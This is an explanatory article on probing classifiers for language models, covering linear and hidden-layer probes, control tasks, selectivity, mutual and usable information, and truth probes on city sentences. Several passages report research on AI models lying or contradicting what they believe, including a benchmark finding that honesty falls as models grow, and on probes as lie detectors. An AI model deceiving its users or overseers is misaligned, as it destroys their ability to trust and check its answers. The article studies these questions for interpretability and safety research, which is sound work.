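# Does a probe read what a model knows, or learn the task itself? Probe diagnostics and their limits for truthfulness

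## What a probe is, and what its success can mean

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input or output, such as a word's part of speech, a review's sentiment, or whether a statement is true. The network stays frozen while the probe trains. If the probe predicts well, people usually conclude that the network represents the property. That conclusion can be wrong in several ways, and researchers have built tests to tell when it holds.

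A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Probing studies usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so among a sentence's activations, only those at the last token can reflect the whole sentence.

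The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is ordinary logistic regression. Training adjusts w and b to make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without influencing it. The main alternative inserts one or more hidden layers between activation and output. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives this probe the form softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative values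 to zero and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Applying g lets the probe respond to combinations of features, which a weighted sum cannot do in general.

Researchers score a probe on examples held out from training. Accuracy is the share of these examples that fall on the right side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. For example, if a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.45 and 0.1, it ranks five of the six true-false pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but could reduce accuracy at the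 old threshold to chance.

### A probe for statements about cities

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a set of sentences of the form "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine," which later studies have reused. Each city appears in one true and one false sentence. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other.

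Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a version of this set to fit a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They fed in each sentence without any question or instruction and took the activation at the final full stop. They subtracted the average activation of the training sentences, which makes the constant b unnecessary, then fitted w on 1,116 sentences and tested it on the other 478. From layer 4 onwards, the probe ranked the held-out sentences almost perfectly.

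On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative sentences ranked the negated ones well too. Someone who ran only the held-out test on layer 4 would have mistakenly concluded that the probe had found a truth direction.

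### Four readings of a high score

What could a near-perfect score on the city sentences mean? There are four possibilities.

(a) The probe may have memorised a mapping from inputs to labels. With 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training sentences, some direction will usually separate the training set under any labels, even random ones. Testing on held-out data removes most of this risk, but not when parts of the input appear in both the training and test sets. If most of the sentences ending in "China" had been true, a probe could have learned the word and scored above chance on new cities. Marks and Tegmark chose their false countries in a way that prevents this. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, measure how much a probe can memorise.

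(b) The probe computed the answer from other information in the activations. Suppose the model retrieves the country where the city lies, and separately keeps the country that the sentence names, but never compares them. A probe with a hidden layer can compare them, using one hidden unit per country that fires only when that country is both the actual and the named one. A linear probe can't, because it only adds a weight for the actual country, a, to a weight for the named country, b. To accept the true combinations, it needs a(France) + b(France) and a(Japan) + b(Japan) to be above the threshold. To reject the false ones, it needs a(France) + b(Japan) and a(Japan) + b(France) to be below it. The two true sums have the same total as the two false sums, so no choice of weights works.

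That is a good argument for linear probes, though it has limits. Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, represents the size of numbers linearly. If a model represents both sizes this way at the last token of a sentence such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", a linear probe can subtract one from the other and judge the sentence without the model having compared them. On sentences with "smaller", the same probe would label true sentences false and false ones true. In LLaMA-2-13B, the true and false sentences of these two kinds separate in opposite directions, as expected if the probe is subtracting, but a feature the model computed itself could produce the same pattern.

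(c) The probe read the intended stored variable. A stored variable is a property that can be read from the activations with little further computation. Here, the model has computed whether the sentence is true, and the probe has located the result in the activations.

(d) The probe read a stored variable that merely agreed with the labels. The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B are a clear example. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a probe might track "close association" instead of truth. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the word "not" stands between them. Association matches truth in affirmative sentences and is its opposite in negated ones, so a probe that tracked it would have an AUROC near 1 on the first and near 0 on the second. A probe that had picked up nothing useful would have scored 0.5 on the negated sentences, so the complete reversal shows that this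 probe reliably tracked something other than truth. A linear probe cannot match city to country by itself, so the model must have done the matching. Poulis and colleagues measured both candidates at layer 7. A direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, compared with about 0.1 for a direction that does not.

Readings (a) and (b) attribute a probe's success to the probe itself, while (c) and (d) attribute it to the model but differ over which variable the probe reads. A test can therefore establish whether the probe or the model is responsible without identifying that variable. For example, a linear probe with no spare capacity may read the wrong variable perfectly.

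None of the four addresses whether the model uses what the probe reads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the procedure. Researchers train the model once, on its own task, and then train the probe on the model's activations; the model's output plays no part in the probe's score. A layer may carry information that no later layer uses, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as "leftover" from earlier processing. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

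### Why a strong enough probe can learn any task

The trouble with readings (a) and (b) is not limited to small data sets. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation losslessly encodes the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Language models meet the condition of lossless encoding. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations in standard transformer language models. Two prompts can collide, meaning they give the same activations, only for a set of parameter values of measure zero. Random initialisation avoids this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not lead into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

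Let H be the map from text to activation, and let z be any property that the text determines, such as grammatical tense or whether the number of letters is odd. Because H never maps two texts to the same activation, it has an inverse on the activations it produces, and the function z(H⁻¹(h)) returns the right label for every text. A perfect probe therefore exists for every such property. The proof also covers randomly initialised networks, so a perfect probe for the truth of city sentences exists even for an untrained network, where the probe would have to supply all the geographical information.

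Even if a probe that recovers the input from the activations exists, training may not find it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the activations determine one correct input and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. The exact recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the activations at every token, not only the last. A linear probe trained on 1,116 examples will not invert a language model, and it has no way to learn the location of a city that is missing from its training data. When it classifies that city correctly, the geographical information came from the model. It remains uncertain how much the probe did with that information, and the uncertainty grows with the size of the probe and of its training set.

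So the question to ask is whether information can be extracted with little further computation, not whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only in the photograph. Information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. The layers had changed the information into a format that a linear classifier could use. This change need not be learned. In a small digit classifier before any training, random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Barez and colleagues distinguish between what is "computable from" a representation and what is "encoded in" it. The difference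 is one of degree, because "little further computation" has no natural cut-off.

### Knowledge, truth and what the probe is for

For many purposes, we want to know what the model takes to be true rather than what is true. A workable definition has to rest on behaviour, so we say that a model knows an answer if it gives that answer consistently across repeated and reworded questions when nothing rewards a false one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by asking a model about a proposition three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and recording "no belief" when the replies conflict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly samples five answers from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant.

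Knowledge in this sense can be false. A model that consistently places a city in the wrong country is inaccurate but not dishonest. Ren and colleagues measured honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

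Probe experiments rarely separate what is true from what the model believes. On easy geography, a capable model believes the true sentences and disbelieves the false ones, so labels for truth are also labels for belief, and we cannot tell from any score which of the two a probe detects. Researchers often make this overlap complete by choosing questions based on the model's answers. Von Klinski and colleagues discard every question that the model gets wrong. For their test of prompted lying in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) likewise keep only trivia questions that the model answers correctly. This selection is sensible when the aim is to catch a model contradicting what it knows.

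The definition is also hard to apply to models trained to say false things. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, may have come to believe it, or may have learned to repeat the claim without any belief about it. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models built by other researchers for experiments of this kind, and found limited evidence that the models genuinely held beliefs that contradicted their statements. They also point out a circularity, because showing that a model secretly believes something else is already a form of lie detection.

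People want a truthfulness probe for cases where asking the model isn't enough because it may lie, above all when no human can check the answer. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that lie detectors will one day justify claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, but they conclude that current methods are far from able to do so. Part of the difficulty is that the training labels come from questions people can answer, and on those questions the truth is the same as what a well-informed person would say. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". A probe could learn either from them, and one that learned to answer as a human would (a "human simulator") would look just as good until it was tested on questions that people get wrong.

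## Random labels as a test of memorising: control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on random labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. They called a task with random labels a control task and built one for each of two standard problems in linguistics.

The simpler problem is part-of-speech tagging. The probe takes the activation of each word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang listed every distinct word in the corpus (a "word type") and drew one tag for each, with common tags more likely than rare ones. Every occurrence of the word then inherits that tag, whatever the context. If the draw makes "run" a determiner, it counts as a determiner both in "a morning run" and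 in "they run to school". They then trained a new probe of the same design on these labels and scored it on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The random tags follow no rule, yet a probe can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences. To do so, it has to work out from the activation which word it is looking at, and then recall that word's tag. Words that are missing from the training data leave it guessing. The best possible control accuracy is therefore

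ceiling = s + (1 − s)·c,

where s is the share of test items whose type appeared in training and c is the accuracy of guessing.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, using nearly 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-annotated grammar. The second problem was to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence, as "dog" is the parent of "the" in "the dog barked". Sentences differ in length, so a word type cannot have a fixed random position as its label. The control task therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules for choosing the parent: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The simplest probe for this problem was bilinear, which scores each pair of words with a single learned matrix.

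| Task | Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
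| Grammatical parent | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical parent | One hidden layer with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task, to 97.3%, and by 21.6 points on the random one. It would be hard to argue from the 97.3% that ELMo stores anything the linear probe missed. The linear probe could also memorise a lot, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

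The results for grammatical parents are harder to interpret. The hidden layer improved accuracy by 3.3 points, but the same probe did slightly better on random pointing than on syntax. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the most accurate ones had hidden layers, and they concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. We cannot determine from selectivity alone whether the extra accuracy came from ELMo or from the probe.

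They also tried several ways of limiting a probe's capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer worked best on tagging. Going from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. Training on fewer sentences also helped on tagging, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a rule than to memorise arbitrary labels, but it badly hurt accuracy on grammatical parents. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped at the right strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time. It slightly lowered the selectivity of the tagging probes with hidden layers but helped the bilinear probe a good deal. Early stopping made little difference on tagging but helped the hidden-layer probes for grammatical parents.

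Standard remedies for overfitting can fail here because researchers usually tune them to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that memorises each word's label shows little gap, since the same words recur in the test sentences.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's two layers. On tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. Several earlier studies had concluded from such results that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang's hypothesis, which fits these results, is that the first layer is closer to the words themselves, so a probe can more easily identify a word and use that as a shortcut to its tag. But for grammatical parents, the bilinear probe was marginally more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

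### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Comparing layers already assumes that the same probe can memorise more easily from some activations than from others. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, based an objection on this. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains a prefix of 200 vectors, places it before the sentence, and reads the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction. They repeated the tests on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset parameters.

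| Method | Tagging (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | Tagging, untrained GPT-2 (%) | Control, untrained GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden units | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Judged by selectivity, the prefix is the least trustworthy of the three probes. Yet on the untrained network, its tagging accuracy barely beat the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, while the other two probes learned a fair amount of tagging by themselves. Resetting the network also lowered control accuracy for all three methods, which should not have happened if control accuracy measured only the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe's control accuracy was instead higher on an untrained recurrent network (75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer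 (71.2%). The effect of training on control accuracy evidently varies with the kind of network.

The objection is right that control accuracy measures how well a particular probe, trained on a particular layer with a particular amount of data, can look up arbitrary labels. The measure is still useful because, when control accuracy is low, arbitrary lookup cannot explain a high score on the real task. If it is high, the probe could have memorised, but we do not know that it did.

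Real tags are easier to memorise than random ones, because words with similar activations tend to share a tag. Control accuracy can therefore understate how accurate a probe could be on the real task by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that choosing probes by selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising over more accurate ones.

In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list control-task baselines among their standards for probing research. They also write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This goes further than the test allows, because a highly selective probe can still compute the answer itself. For example, Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often labelled "Systems" in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular.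 They suspect that the probe combined one sign that the word was plural with another that it was a name. A handful of hidden units could do this, far fewer than a probe would need to memorise a vocabulary.

### What to randomise

Researchers were still using the original design in 2023, when Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, assigned random tags to words and probed RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer. Their probe scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, and they accepted the selectivity of 33 points as in line with earlier work. There is no agreed pass mark for selectivity, and the figures are hard to compare across data sets because the highest possible score on random tags depends on how many of the test words also appear in training.

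When labels do not belong to individual words, a control task needs a substitute for the word type. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used the position in a text. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations while it reasoned through questions in writing, then copied each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. An activation counted as positive if the second run gave the correct answer. Linear probes trained to predict this from the activation alone reached an average AUROC of 0.836 at layer 29 across 25 tasks, on held-out questions.

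Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, however, so a probe could have scored well simply by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to check this:

- In the first, all activations at the same position share one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions. The average AUROC was 0.615, for a selectivity of 0.221.
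- In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but nothing else in the activation predicts the label. The average AUROC was 0.552, for a selectivity of 0.284.

The second control is more informative because it measures how much the suspected shortcut helps. Knowing the success rate of each position raises the score about 0.05 above chance, which cannot account for the real probes' 0.836. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar, with 0.796 for the real probes and 0.599 and 0.532 for the controls. The controls also revealed a failure on one task, which involves judging causes. The Qwen probe scored 0.524 on it, slightly below the probe trained on random labels for positions.

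These controls work because the same positions appear in every question, including the test questions. Other recent designs lack this repetition. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied small networks that track a running quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. For the control, Jiang swapped whole sequences of labels between strings. Control accuracy on the odd-or-even task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. But the test strings were new, and labels borrowed from another string carry no information about them, so no probe of any size could have beaten guessing on the control.

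The same is true of *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which shuffled a three-way label separately for every example. Average accuracy fell to 0.332, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 for the real labels across 13 models. The paper treats this as evidence that the probes rely on meaningful labels. However, a probe with unlimited capacity to memorise would also have scored about a third, because nothing in the training data could help it on the test data. A control like this can reveal a mistake in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into training, but it does not measure the probe's capacity.

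Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) reasonably left control tasks out of *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets. Because no test word was seen in training (s = 0), a probe could do no better than guessing on a per-word control task, and memorised words can't explain the held-out score on the real task.

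### A control task for truth

For example, suppose the city sentences cover 800 cities, with one true and one false sentence for each. That makes 1,600 sentences, about as many as Poulis and colleagues used. We train on a random 70% of them, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does for its simple statements, and test on the rest.

The obvious control task would label each sentence by a coin flip. No sentence appears twice, so s = 0 and the ceiling on control accuracy is 50%. Selectivity is then the real accuracy minus 50 points. A probe that scores 97% on truth has a selectivity of about 47 points whether it has four thousand weights or four million, so selectivity adds no information to the held-out score.

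The control task can instead flip one coin per city and give the result to both of its sentences. For about 70% of the test sentences, the other sentence about the same city is in the training set, so the ceiling becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. Suppose a probe scores 99% on truth and 78% on this control, for a selectivity of 21 points. Guessing on the unseen cities contributes 15 of the 78 points. The other 63 come from the 70% of sentences whose city it has seen, so it has memorised cities well enough to label 63/70, or 90%, of those sentences correctly.

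The probe cannot have reached 99% on truth by memorising a label for each city. The two sentences about a city have opposite truth values, so a probe that memorised labels would misclassify every test sentence about a city it saw in training. Guessing on the rest, it would score 15% overall.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a case where memorising backfired in this way. One of its baselines was a classifier that used only the wording of a sentence, without access to a language model. After training on the affirmative city sentences, it scored 0.35 on the negated ones, where chance is 0.5, because it had memorised pairs of city and country that all reappear in the negated set with the opposite label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing as a safeguard in a much larger data set drawn from Wikidata. Each subject, such as a person who served in the army, appears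 in one true and one false statement, so its identity alone does not reveal the label.

Suppose instead that each city keeps a single label. We write one sentence per city, true for half of them and false for the rest, and rephrase each in ten ways to get 8,000 sentences. After a random split, almost every test sentence has a rephrased version in the training set. The ceiling on the per-city control rises to almost 100%, and a probe that memorises cities can score just as high on truth. A linear probe may well be able to memorise them. If the ten activations for each city lie close together, it has to separate only about 800 clusters, and it has 4,096 weights to do it with. Scores of 99% on truth and 97% on the control would here be a serious warning that the probe may have memorised the cities.

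| Data and split | Ceiling on the per-city control | Best score on truth from memorised cities |
|---|---|---|
| One true and one false sentence per city, split at random | 85% | 15% |
| Ten versions of one sentence per city, split at random | About 100% | About 100% |
| Either data set, with no city in both training and test | 50% | 50% |

The right unit to randomise is whatever appears in both training and test with the same truth label, such as a city, a question that several answers share, or a story that several statements are based on. Keeping each unit on one side of the split is simpler and removes the memorisation problem altogether. A control task is more useful when the units can't be split this way, as with positions in a text.

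Li and colleagues' objection also applies here. A truth probe usually reads the activation at the full stop, so its control accuracy depends on how much of the city's identity is still readable there. If the city becomes harder to identify from one layer to the next, selectivity will rise even when truth has become no easier to read.

A good result on the per-city control counts against only one of the four readings of a high score, (a), and only against the possibility that the probe memorised cities. It does not exclude (b), in which the probe computes the answer. The linear probe that compares two numbers by subtraction would have high selectivity, because subtraction does not help predict coin flips. Measuring how much work the probe does requires other tools, such as description length.

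The control task also cannot separate (c), the intended variable, from (d), a variable that happens to match it. Its random labels are unrelated to truth, to whatever the early-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B were tracking, and to what people commonly believe. On sentences as uncontroversial as those of Marks and Tegmark, a probe that tracks what a well-informed person would say can have exactly the same selectivity as one that tracks what the model knows.

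## How much information is there, and how much work does the probe do?

Control tasks depend on a distinction between a probe that learned the task and one that found the answer in the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call this distinction a "false dichotomy". They start from a reasonable definition of probing and conclude that probing reveals nothing about a network.

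### The argument from mutual information

The argument relies on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a label T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A true/false label that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty a perfect reasoner would still have about the label T after seeing the activation R.

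The first premise is that researchers probe a network to find out how much information its activations carry about a label, and that the natural measure of this is mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to estimate this quantity with a probe. A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ q over the examples, where q is the probability it gives to the correct label. This loss has two parts:

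loss = H(T | R) + KL(p‖q).

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits wasted because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) − loss is at most I(T;R), and a probe that learns the task better gives a closer estimate. For example, English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits in the corpus that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used. Their best probe on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size.

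The last premise, the data-processing inequality, is that computing something from data can lose information about a label but never add any. A network computes its activations R from the sentence S, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues assumed that BERT, like the models that Nikolaou and colleagues later studied, never gives two sentences the same activations. Under that assumption, the inequality also holds in the other direction, so the two quantities are equal. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this without running any experiment.

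### Control functions and gain

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed measuring what the activations add to a simple baseline. A control function c takes an activation and discards part of its content. Theirs identify the word from its activation and look up a fixed vector for that word, which removes the influence of the rest of the sentence. The gain is the information lost in this step:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

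To estimate it, they trained 50 probes on BERT's activations and 50 on the fixed vectors, kept the best from each set, and took the difference between their losses. The fixed vectors came from fastText, which learns one vector per word from a large body of text. They tested the probes in eleven languages on part-of-speech tags and on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object.

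| Task and language | Label entropy (bits) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Gain | Gain as share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 4.4% |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 8.8% |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | −4.2% |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 12.2% |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

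BERT improved on fastText for part-of-speech tags in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9%. For dependency labels, it improved in all eleven, by at most 12%. Most of the information needed for tagging is evidently in the word itself.

The true gain cannot be negative, because discarding content cannot add information. The negative gains arose because, with limited training data, the probe on BERT fell further short of a perfect probe than the probe on fastText did. A second baseline gave each word its own vector without pretraining, and in English it left a loss of 0.64 bits, compared with 0.39 for fastText. Both vectors identify the word, so both carry the same mutual information with the tag, and perfect probes would have scored the same on them. The gap of 0.25 bits reflects only how easily a probe could learn from each, which the theory leaves out. Pimentel, Valvoda and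 colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". They add that with perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that a sentence gives about a tag beyond what the word gives, which is a property of the language rather than of BERT.

### Splitting the loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same equation:

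loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q).

The labels fix H(T), so the loss varies only with the mutual information and the divergence. Because the divergence is never negative, a loss near zero requires both high mutual information, meaning the activations are rich, and a low divergence, meaning the probe learned the task. A single probe's low loss therefore can't be credited to just one of them. The equation is more useful for comparing layers. If every layer preserves the text, I(T;R) is the same at all of them, and any difference in loss comes from the divergence. The same kind of probe, with the same training data, then came closer to the best possible predictions on one layer than on another, which depends on the format of the activations as much as on the probe.

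Zhu and Rudzicz also compared control tasks with control functions. If we score a control task by loss instead of accuracy, the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task estimates I(T;R), up to a constant. The error in this estimate is the difference between two divergences, one for each probe. The gain estimated with a control function has an error of the same form, and under perfect randomisation the two errors differ only by terms unrelated to the activations.

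The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's are not, because each word keeps the same random tag throughout. The full equivalence holds only for labels drawn afresh for every example, and such labels cannot measure memorisation. The experiments are also less convincing than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain, and found rank correlations between the two of 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate no better (0.06 to 0.18). All of these correlations are weak, so the choice of criterion could easily change which probe a researcher selects.

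### Information that a limited probe can use

The mutual-information argument is valid, but its first premise is weak. Mutual information describes what a reasoner with unlimited computation could learn from a network, while people who probe one usually want to know what information is easy to extract from it. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small perfectly, but it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even with access to the model's weights.

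Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the limit on computation part of the definition. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code, which contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. To define usable information, we choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach when it sees the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without it. Then

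I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a layer of a network can too.

Suppose the city sentences involve only two countries, France and Japan, and come in four equally common kinds, depending on which country the city is in and which country the sentence names. Suppose also that an early layer stores both of these countries but has not compared them. The activation determines whether the sentence is true, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No linear probe can separate the true combinations from the false ones, and the best one gives every sentence a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. If a later layer compares the countries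 and writes the result along one direction, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. A probe with a hidden layer could use the full bit at either layer.

This gives "stored variable" a precise meaning, but only relative to the chosen family V, and the theory doesn't determine which family to choose. One practical advantage of small families is that researchers can reliably estimate usable information from samples, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples.

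Usable information also allows a better comparison with a baseline. Suppose a word's identity determines half the tags and its activation determines only the other half. Probes trained on each get equal scores, so subtracting one score from the other suggests that the activation adds nothing. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead trains one probe on the baseline and a vector of zeros, and another on the baseline and the activation. The drop in loss from the first probe to the second is the information that the activation adds for that family of probes.

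### Limiting the probe, or limiting its data

Choosing the simplest possible probe does not solve the problem of which family of probes to use. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show in *Pareto Probing* that it leads to absurd results. They measured the complexity of a linear probe by the nuclear norm of its weight matrix, roughly the matrix's overall size. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that merely identify the word gave more accurate part-of-speech probes than BERT did at every level of complexity. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which these vectors provide in the most convenient form. Judging probes by accuracy alone brings back the earlier problem that a perfect probe could have worked from the sentence itself.

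They propose reporting both by plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping the probes that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it gives the representation a single score. For probes with hidden layers, they measured complexity by how well the same design could fit shuffled training labels. On the harder task of reconstructing a sentence's whole grammatical tree in English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and word identity 0.32. BERT's advantage had been hard to see on part-of-speech tags, because looking up each word's label in the training set already gives 86% accuracy in English.

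Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead of the probe. They treat the probe as an agent that starts with a prior over its parameters and updates it on a set d of N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which seeing the activation improves the agent's predictions:

I(R→T | d) = H(T | d) − H(T | R, d),

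where both terms are average losses on real data. It is zero before the agent has seen any examples. With unlimited examples, it approaches the information usable by the agent's family of probes, or the full mutual information if that family contains the true distribution. A property is easy to extract if the curve rises quickly.

Between these extremes, the value can be negative. With few examples, probes on BERT's activations overfitted and predicted English dependency labels worse than label frequencies alone. Given enough English examples, probes on random word vectors slowly approached the part-of-speech tagging performance of probes on fastText vectors. This fits the theory, because both kinds of vector have the same mutual information with the tag.

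### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures a probe's errors and the effort of learning the probe in the same unit, bits. In the paper's setup, Alice has activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every label.

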